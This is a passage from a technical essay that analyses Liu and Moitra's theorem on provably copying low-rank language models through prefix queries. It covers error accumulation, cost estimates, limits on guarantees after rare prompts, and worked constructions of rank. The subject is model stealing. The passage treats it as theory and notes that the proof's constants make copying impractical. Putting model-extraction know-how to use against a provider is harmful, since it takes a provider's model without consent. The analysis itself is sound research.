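The last addition comes from histories that small coefficients can't represent. The projection inequality doesn't apply to these, since the true row isn't in the allowed set. Their combined probability is at most Tη, and the proof assumes each one adds the largest possible amount, 5T log(1/c). With T = 100, O = 2, S = 10 and η = 10^−50, they add about 10^−39 to the average, while the lemma allows 3 × 10^−25 per token.

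After 100 tokens, the average divergence is therefore at most 3 × 10^−23. If an error of 10^−25 had instead doubled at each step, the bound would have grown to about 100,000, which is far too large to be informative.

To turn this into a bound on total variation distance, the proof first raises the entries in the copy's rows to at least the minimum and rescales the rows so that they are proper distributions. It then rounds the bound on the average divergence up to η^0.4, or 10^−20 in the example. By Pinsker's inequality, a row can have an L1 error above 10^−5 only if its divergence is at least 5 × 10^−11. Since the average is at most 10^−20, no more than about 2 in 10 billion histories can have an error that large.

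For all other histories, the copy's next-token probabilities are within a total variation distance of 2 × 10^−5 of the true ones. To combine the two cases, Liu and Moitra imagine a hybrid source that behaves like the copy until it reaches a bad history and from then on uses the correct probabilities. The hybrid differs from the copy only on the rare strings that pass through a bad history. It differs from the simulated model by a small amount at each token, and these amounts add up over the length of the string. The final bound on the total variation distance is

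10 × T × η^0.1,

which is 0.01 for T = 100 and η = 10^−50.

The same growth of coefficients occurs when the linear relations are between logits. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* describes an exact low-logit-rank model as a hidden vector that is multiplied, after each token, by a matrix that depends only on the token and its position. Its learning algorithm still has to keep the coefficients from growing, and uses linear programming to do so.

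### Computation at inference time

In most learning problems, estimating the parameters is hard and sampling from the result is trivial. Here the copier solves a new optimisation problem for every token it generates, which makes the guarantee possible. Liu and Moitra present this as an example of how letting a model solve harder problems at inference time, when it produces output, can greatly improve its performance. They connect this to o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024 that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and note that there is little theory on the provable benefits of such computation. The abstract of the STOC version repeats the claim about performance, with the qualification "at least theoretically".

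The copier stores the same description whether it uses fixed transitions or the convex programme, but only the convex programme comes with a polynomial guarantee for every low-rank model. The copier can't easily compute the projections in advance, because the right projection depends on the current target, which depends on the whole string so far, and there are exponentially many strings.

Liu and Moitra prove that their sampler works and show how errors can grow under fixed transitions, but they don't prove that every sampler with fast, precomputed updates must fail. Such a sampler can represent any low-rank model exactly, using one matrix per token and position. The errors arise because the copier has to estimate those matrices from samples. The extra computation corrects for these errors, though Kakade and colleagues had already copied high-fidelity models without it.

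The resemblance to o1 is also loose. A reasoning model can use more computation on a harder question, which its developers hope will improve the answer. Liu and Moitra's copier solves one problem of limited size per token, and further computation doesn't help once it has found the minimum. It doesn't compare alternative continuations or revise earlier tokens. It is also meant only to match the original model's probabilities, including those of its mistakes. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much the projection would improve a copy in practice, or how often fixed transitions would have been good enough.

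## What the guarantee promises and what it costs

The theorem compares the copy with the original when both start from the empty string. People usually start a language model from a prompt they have written, and the guarantee is weaker for text generated after such a prompt.

### Prompts the model would rarely write

Suppose the original model gives a prompt probability p, and the copy is within total variation distance η of the original. Differences in what follows the prompt are weighted by p in the overall distance, so the two distributions over continuations can differ by as much as η/p. With η = 0.01, this limit is 0.02 for a prompt with probability 50% and 0.2 for one with probability 5%. For a prompt with probability 1% or less, the guarantee doesn't restrict the continuations, because total variation distance can never exceed 1. The copy can be wrong about everything that follows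 a one-in-a-million prompt and add at most one in a million to the overall distance.

Almost every prompt of 50 tokens is far rarer than that, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular one. It does limit the average error. If the original model generates the prompts, the average distance between its distribution over continuations and the copy's is at most 2η. With η = 0.01, at most a fifth of such prompts can have an error above 0.1. But a person's prompts may look nothing like the original's output, in which case this average doesn't limit the error on them.

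A copier who cares about unusual prompts could choose a smaller η. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 after a one-in-a-million prompt would take η = 10^−7, which requires a very large number of queries under this proof.

If the copier knows the prompt in advance, it can do better by putting the prompt in front of every query and running the whole algorithm on the model that results. The original model, started from that prompt, is a language model over shorter strings. Its rank is still at most S, because the rows of its continuation matrices are also rows of the original's matrices. The theorem therefore guarantees an error of at most η after the prompt, however rare the prompt is. This takes a separate run for each prompt, and it doesn't help with prompts the copier doesn't anticipate, such as the password in the earlier example.

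This limits how well model stealing can help find a model's vulnerabilities, a use Liu and Moitra mention because stolen models often inherit them. The theorem supports this use for faults that appear regularly in the original's ordinary output. The copy may lack a fault that only a one-in-a-million prompt triggers, and after rare prompts it may have faults that the original doesn't.

### When the copier doesn't know the rank

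The copier has to supply S, which affects how many histories and futures the copier draws, how small a direction the robust spanner algorithm keeps, and how large the coefficients may be during sampling.

The theorem still applies if the guess for the rank, S, is too high, but the proof then uses more random histories. For example, S = 20 is valid for a model of rank 2, because its rank is at most 20. But the proof's formula for the number of histories contains the tenth power of S, so guessing 20 instead of 2 multiplies that number by at least 10 billion. A safe upper limit always exists, because a matrix's rank can't exceed its number of rows or columns. With two tokens, this limit is 32 for strings of length 10, but about 10^15 for strings of length 100.

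The theorem guarantees nothing if the guess is too low. For example, with a single spanning prefix, xx, at length two, the copy of the two-state machine would treat all histories of that length alike. It would give x a probability of 0.701 after yy, where the true probability is 0.299.

Liu and Moitra's pseudocode keeps a spanning prefix for every direction above the threshold and doesn't cut the list at S. If it returns more than S prefixes, the copier knows that the guess was too low. But the copier can't rely on this warning, because a low guess also makes it draw fewer histories, and the missing directions may not appear among them.

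The copier can get around the problem by checking its copies, although the paper doesn't describe this. It makes a copy with S = 1, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. To check each copy, it draws strings from the original and compares the two models' next-token probabilities after every prefix of those strings. It gets the original's probabilities by repeating queries, and the copy's by running the sampling procedure with the tokens fixed in advance. The total variation distance between the two models is at most the sum, over the T positions, of the average next-token distances. A small enough sum therefore shows that the copy is good, whatever value of S produced it.

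A good copy will pass this check if the copier sets the target accuracy somewhat finer than η/T. Since each guess is double the last, the copier never has to guess above 2S, and the total work remains polynomial.

The same check also catches failed runs. The theorem uses η for both the error and the probability of failure, so without the check, getting a failure rate of one in a million would mean setting η = 10^−6 and spending resources on accuracy that may not be needed. Kakade and colleagues use a separate parameter, δ, for the probability of failure, and their running time grows only polynomially in log(1/δ).

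### Tracing the cost through a toy case

Theorem 1.3 gives a polynomial bound on the resources required without specifying the exponents, but several lemmas contain explicit formulas. The figures below are for a model with S = 2, O = 2 and T = 10, with η = 0.1. They are calculated from the proof's unoptimised constants, so a real run might need far less than the proof requires.

The cost starts with the accuracy. The analysis of the sampler ends with an error of 10 × T × η^0.1, so to get the error down to the η that the theorem promises, Liu and Moitra replace η inside the proof with

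(0.1η/T)^10 = (0.001)^10 = 10^−30.

This internal accuracy then goes into the earlier formula for k, the number of futures per prefix, here for the final short vectors:

k ≥ 100 × m × r⁴ × log⁴(m/(τδγ)) / γ².

Here m = 6, for two spanning prefixes and four one-token extensions, and r = 10S = 20. The allowed error γ is 10^−30. The floor τ is c^T, where c is the internal accuracy raised to the power 10OTS = 400. That makes c = 10^−12,000 and τ = 10^−120,000. The natural logarithm in the formula is then about 276,000, and its fourth power is about 5.8 × 10^21. The result is

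k ≥ 100 × 6 × 160,000 × 5.8 × 10^21 / 10^−60 ≈ 6 × 10^89.

Dividing by γ² accounts for 60 of these roughly 90 powers of ten, and the logarithm accounts for nearly 22. But once the first token is fixed, a prefix of this model has at most 512 different futures, so nearly all the draws would be repeats.

Drawing these futures from the simulated model takes computing time and memory but no queries to the original. In the toy case, the copier has to query the original on only 1,023 prefixes, but its next-token estimates have to be extremely accurate because the pool contains so many random histories.

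Let ε be the share of histories that the spanning prefixes may fail to represent. The more futures the copier draws, the more likely it is to store one with too small or negative a value, and to rule this out the proof needs ε to be below about (6Smk)^−5, or 10^−458. Lemma 5.4 then asks for

(S/ε)^10 × log(1/δ) ≈ 10^4,585

random histories. Call this number N.

The proof also requires avoiding futures whose simulated probabilities are badly wrong. It bounds the probability of drawing such a future by 2km²√a, where a is the accuracy of the simulated model and k and m now refer to the pool. Both k and m are at least N, so the bound is below 1 only if a is less than 1/(4N⁶). Estimating one next-token probability to that accuracy takes about 1/(4a²) queries, or 4N¹². In the toy case, this is about 10^55,022 queries for each prefix.

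| Quantity | Size in the proof | Toy case | Power of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| internal accuracy | (0.1η/T)^10 | 10^−30 | −10 |
| final futures per prefix, k | formula above | 6 × 10^89 | 28 |
| share of histories missed, ε | (6Smk)^−5 | 10^−458 | −140 |
| random histories, N | (S/ε)^10 × log(1/δ) | 10^4,585 | 1,400 |
| queries per prefix | 4N^12 | 10^55,022 | 16,800 |

The last column shows how each quantity changes with string length when S, O and η are fixed, ignoring logarithms of T. The exponents build up because each stage of the proof raises the previous stage's requirement to a higher power.

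For comparison, a learner could ignore the low-rank structure, draw complete strings, and record how often each of the 1,024 possible strings appears. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) gives a sample size of order |X|/ε² for a domain of |X| outcomes and an error of ε, which is about 100,000 here. An explicit inequality by Berend and Kontorovich, which *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) uses, gives a smaller number. After n samples, the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true distribution is at least ε with probability at most

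exp(−2n(ε − √(|X|/4n))²).

With |X| = 1,024 and ε = 0.1, 29,200 strings bring this below 10%. This matches the theorem's guarantee with η = 0.1, and a laptop could do the computation in a moment.

### What "polynomial" still establishes

Counting strings becomes impractical as they get longer, because each extra token doubles the number of samples needed, which reaches about 3 × 10^31 at T = 100. The proof's requirements grow much more slowly for long strings. Doubling T from 10 to 20 multiplies k by about 400 million, and the factor falls slightly with each further doubling, towards 2^28.

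The polynomial is therefore smaller only for very long strings. The formula for k falls below what counting requires at about T = 450, when both are around 10^137. The number of queries per prefix does so at about T = 450,000, when both have more than 130,000 digits. The proof's own settings would not make copying practical at any length.

The theorem shows that copying a low-rank model has no exponential barrier when the learner can choose prefixes. The exponents are enormous but the same for every low-rank model. The fidelity-based guarantee of Kakade and colleagues does not have uniform exponents. Liu and Moitra conclude that rank can serve as a proxy for how hard a model is to steal, and they compare it with Bellman rank, a measure from reinforcement learning that helps to predict how much data a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy.

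Moitra says in his slides that theorists don't always choose problems for their practical impact today, and that the aim is to build conceptual understanding for tomorrow. On that view, the algorithm's existence matters more than its large exponents. The exponents also make the theorem a poor guide to security. It doesn't show that anyone could copy a low-rank model in practice, and the huge constants don't show that such a model is safe, because a better proof or a simpler algorithm could remove most of them.

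Some of the excess comes from the tenth power in the internal accuracy, which results from how the proof converts an average KL divergence into a total variation distance, with generous rounding at each step. Averaging Pinsker's inequality directly would allow an internal accuracy of 10^−15 in the toy case and reduce k from 6 × 10^89 to less than 10^59. The (S/ε)^10 histories are also far more than the roughly S/ε suggested by the earlier symmetry argument, though that argument limits only the average miss rate.

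These changes would still leave the bound far too large to use. To find out how many queries the algorithm needs in practice, someone would have to run it with much smaller settings and measure the error.

### A conflict over sampling time

The claim in Theorem 1.3 is stronger for generating strings than for learning. Under the theorem, the time to draw a string from the copy is polynomial in S, O, T and log(1/η), so sampling would slow down only slightly as the copy became more accurate. If η goes from 0.1 to 0.01, log(1/η) doubles.

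The algorithm in the paper doesn't seem to achieve this. Liu and Moitra give the length of each stored vector as polynomial in 1/η. The convex programme has a constraint for each entry, and the divergence that the sampler minimises has a term for each entry. The algorithm therefore has to read every entry, which alone takes time polynomial in 1/η. By the formula for k, reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the vectors more than 10^20 times longer.

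Merging repeated futures would solve this in the toy case, where each vector would have at most 512 different entries, but it wouldn't help much for long strings, whose futures rarely repeat. The copier also can't simply store fewer futures, because the proof relies on them to preserve the KL divergence accurately.

The logarithmic figure appears in one sentence of the proof, without a derivation. It may refer only to the precision of the convex solver, since the number of steps in standard solvers grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The abstract of the STOC version by Liu and Moitra doesn't mention sampling time, and in his slides Moitra claims only that the distribution can be sampled efficiently.

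The main result holds despite the conflict, because sampling still takes polynomial time with 1/η in place of log(1/η). But a more accurate copy would be much slower to use, as well as harder to learn.

### How many queries are necessary

Liu and Moitra don't prove a lower bound on how many queries any copier must make, but a simple example gives one. Suppose the first token takes one of S values with equal probability, and each value leads to its own unrelated distribution for the second token. The rank is at most S, and the copier has to learn S separate distributions over O tokens. Learning each one to within η takes on the order of O/η² samples, so the copier needs S × O/η² queries in total, up to a constant factor.

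In the toy case, this lower bound is about 400. Counting needs 29,200, which is within a factor of 100 of the bound, while the number the proof requires has more than 55,000 digits. The bound is probably too low for long strings, because it considers only two tokens. It doesn't show how the number needed must grow with T, or whether it must be larger for models with unfavourable bases.

*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) proves a query lower bound for a related task, sampling approximately from a distribution, but this doesn't close the gap for copying. Its proof hides a value in a randomly constructed instance and shows that the answers to a limited number of queries hardly depend on that value, so an algorithm with too few queries can't reliably guess it. A similar construction might work for copying, but the value would have to stay hidden in a low-rank model,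 where a few histories determine how all the others continue.

*Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) studies how to learn a discrete distribution when the learner can make only a given family of conditional queries. A copier whose provider blocks some prompts faces a similar restriction. Liu and Moitra's proof doesn't cover such a copier, because their algorithm must be able to query any prefix its calculations reach.

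The follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, does not change the exponents for rank-S models either, because its algorithm is for models with low logit rank.

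## Constructed distributions that meet or fail the low-rank condition

The resource requirements in the proof all grow with the rank S, so the theorem is useful only for low-rank models. For some simple distributions, we can work out the rank by hand.

### Mixtures and short memories

Suppose a source makes a hidden choice of one of k models and uses that model to draw every token in the string independently. The history then matters only as evidence about which model the source picked. Every row is a weighted average of the same k rows, one per model, so the rank is at most k for strings of any length.

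Consecutive flips of one coin, chosen at random from three that land on x with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, form a source of rank three when the strings have length four. The continuation matrix has rank three after two tokens. After three tokens it has rank two, because only two futures are left and each has one column. The definition uses the highest rank at any length. By the same reasoning, the rank of a mixture of more complicated models is at most the sum of the ranks of its components.

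Models that predict each token from only the previous n tokens form another simple family. Histories that end in the same n tokens have the same row, so there are at most O^n different rows and the rank is at most O^n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this limit is 50,000 for n = 1 and 2.5 billion for n = 2.

Some sources reach the limit, such as one that picks two random tokens and repeats that pair until the string ends. Each of the 2.5 billion possible pairs determines a different future, so no pair's row is a linear combination of the others.

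A distribution with long memory can still have low rank. In the noisy parity source, the last bit can depend on bits from anywhere in the string, but the rank is two.

### Rank and the number of hidden states

An HMM whose rank is below its number of states sometimes has more states than it needs. In an example from *On Restricted Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2016), a source emits one of three tokens with equal probability, then emits b₁ with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the first token, and b₂ otherwise. The obvious design has a separate state for each first token, but two states are enough if one always emits b₁, the other always emits b₂, and the source enters them with probabilities that depend on the first token.

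In other cases, an HMM needs more states than the rank, because it can't use negative numbers. The non-negative rank of a matrix is the smallest N for which the matrix is the product of two matrices without negative entries, the first with N columns and the second with N rows. Ordinary rank allows negative entries in these factors, so it is never larger than the non-negative rank. *Learning Hidden Markov Models using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2008) equates the non-negative rank with the size of the smallest hidden-state model that fits the data.

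The two ranks differ for a source with four tokens arranged in a circle. The first token is random, and the second is either the same token or the next one around the circle.

| First token | then a | then b | then c | then d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The row for a equals the row for b minus the row for c plus the row for d, so the rank is three. But an HMM needs four different states after the first token, one for each of the strings aa, bb, cc and dd. Suppose one state could produce both the second a in aa and the second b in bb. The HMM could then reach that state after b and emit a, but a never follows b. The same problem arises for any other two tokens, because at least one never follows the other.

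The gap can be enormous. Consider a source that emits two strings of n bits each, u and then v. Let k be the number of positions where both have a 1, and let the probability of the whole string be proportional to (1 − k)². Writing uᵢ and vᵢ for the individual bits,

(1 − k)² = 1 − Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ uᵢuⱼvᵢvⱼ.

Each of the 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 terms is a function of u times a function of v, so the rank at the midpoint is at most the number of terms, which is 5,051 for n = 100. The same expansion gives the same bound at every other length.

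An HMM for this source needs at least 1.5^n states, or about 4 × 10^17 for n = 100. The bound follows from counting the pairs of strings (u, v) that never both have a 1 in the same position. There are 3^n such pairs, since each position allows three combinations of bits, and all of them have positive probability. Each pair needs a midpoint state that can follow u and emit v.

Each state can serve at most 2^n of the 3^n pairs with no shared 1, because pairs with exactly one shared 1 are impossible. If we add one bit to each string, there are three ways to avoid a shared 1 in the new position. A state that served all three for the same pair could also produce a 1 in both strings, which is forbidden, so it can serve at most two. Induction on n then gives the limit of 2^n, so at least 3^n/2^n = (3/2)^n states are needed.

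Even a fixed rank doesn't limit the number of states. *Matrix product operators and states* (2014) cites families of matrices whose rank stays bounded while their positive semidefinite rank grows without limit. Positive semidefinite rank is the quantum counterpart of non-negative rank and never exceeds it, so the non-negative rank also grows without limit.

Finding the smallest HMM is also hard. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) credits Vavasis with proving that computing the non-negative rank is NP-hard. It also gives a method for checking whether an m × k matrix has non-negative rank r in time of order (mk)^(r²). That is polynomial for a fixed r, but for a 100 × 100 matrix and r = 5 it is 10^100. Liu and Moitra's copier avoids this problem because it never searches for hidden states.

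### A string followed by its copy

If a source emits 20 random bits and then repeats them exactly, each 20-bit history has only one possible future, and no two histories have the same future. The continuation matrix at the midpoint is therefore an identity matrix with rank 2^20 = 1,048,576. In general, for an alphabet of size O and sequences of length T, a random string of length T/2 followed by its copy has rank O^(T/2), the highest possible for any model with that O and T.

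No model of much lower rank comes close to this source. If a square table has rank S and its rows are probability distributions, its diagonal entries add up to at most S, because their sum equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues, and at most S of these are non-zero and none exceeds 1 in absolute value. A low-rank model therefore can't reliably repeat many different half-strings. Together with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bound on the diagonal shows that every rank-S model is at a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(S/2^20) from the source, which is about 0.99 for S = 100.

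Yet a copier can discover the rule with a few queries. When it submits a random 20-bit prefix, it gets the same 20 bits back. A random reply would match about once in a million tries, so two or three matches make the rule fairly obvious. To check the rule more carefully, the copier can draw 459 complete strings. If the rule failed for more than 1% of strings, the chance of seeing no failure would be below 1%.

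The copier can learn this source without assuming that it repeats itself. It only needs to assume that each bit in the second half is the parity of some subset of the first 20. This allows 2^400 possible rules, but the equations contain no noise, so the copier can solve them by elimination. Thirty random strings are enough to identify the rule with probability above 99.9%. This source is therefore easy to learn from random strings even though its rank is over a million, while theorists believe that noisy parity, which has rank two, is hard to learn that way.

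Some high-rank sources are hard to copy. Suppose a source emits 20 random bits and then looks up the next 20 in a secret table filled at random. The rank is the number of different strings in the table, about 663,000, which is lower than for the repeated string. But knowing some entries doesn't help to predict the others, so a copy with an error of at most 0.1 requires about 940,000 entries.

Low rank is therefore sufficient for efficient copying but not necessary. Liu and Moitra suggest that rank can serve as a proxy for how hard a model is to steal, but a high rank doesn't prove that a model is secure. A provider could give a model a huge rank by making it repeat every answer, and a copier could still copy the first half of the output and repeat it.

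The repeated string looks much simpler in terms of logits. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, show that models with low logit rank can express copying. Exact repetition would require the logarithm of zero, so suppose the source repeats each bit correctly with probability 0.999999. With two tokens, a mean-centred logit is half the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which here is about 6.9 or −6.9, depending on one bit of the first half. If we write the bits as 1 and −1, every logit after the midpoint is a fixed number times one of the 20 bits, so the logit table has rank 20 there instead of 1,048,576.

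A distribution can have low rank without having low logit rank. For example, a mixture of two biased coins has rank two, but its exact logit rank grows with the length of the string, because the logarithm of a weighted average of probabilities is generally not a linear combination of their logarithms.

### How close to low rank is close enough

A tiny change to a source can greatly increase its exact rank. Suppose each bit in the second half of the repeated string matches the original with probability 0.5001. The source is then within total variation distance 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 of a source of 40 fair coin tosses, which has rank one, but it still has rank 1,048,576. The noise acts on each bit separately through an invertible matrix, so multiplying the midpoint matrix by the inverses gives back the identity. Multiplication can't raise the rank, so the midpoint matrix must already have the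 same rank as the identity.

Theorem 1.3 assumes that the rank is exactly S, but its proof also allows small departures from rank S, because sampling errors already make the copier's simulated model only approximately low-rank. Liu and Moitra's lemmas about the learning stage assume only that this model is "ε-conditionally close" to some distribution of rank S, meaning that after every prefix, the two next-token distributions are within total variation distance ε of each other. If the original model is itself slightly away from rank S, that difference takes up part of ε and leaves the rest for sampling errors.

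The lemmas require ε to be below an inverse polynomial in S, O, T, 1/η and the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For the toy case in the previous section, with strings of only ten tokens, the proof's constants require ε to be below 10^−27,500. The source that repeats bits with probability 0.5001 far exceeds this limit, even though fair coin tosses copy it almost perfectly.

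The condition also has to hold after every prefix, however unlikely. Suppose a source emits 100 fair coin tosses, except that when the first 30 are all ones, it emits 35 more random bits and then repeats those 35. This source is within total variation distance 10^−9 of one that only tosses coins. But during the repetition, its next-token distribution differs from a fair coin's by 0.5, so the lemmas don't justify treating it as a rank-one source when copying it.

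Increasing the rank S doesn't necessarily help, because it allows a closer approximation but the proof then requires a smaller ε. The guarantee applies only if the approximation error falls faster than a high power of 1/S. This excludes models whose low-rank approximations improve only gradually as the rank increases, even if a moderate rank would be good enough for practical use.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* relaxes the requirement about prefixes. It averages the approximation error in the logits over histories and futures drawn mostly from the model itself, so rare prefixes have little effect. But its theorem still requires the error at logit rank d to be at most 1/d^C for some large constant C, and in the real model that the paper measures, the error falls only as about 1/d^0.1.
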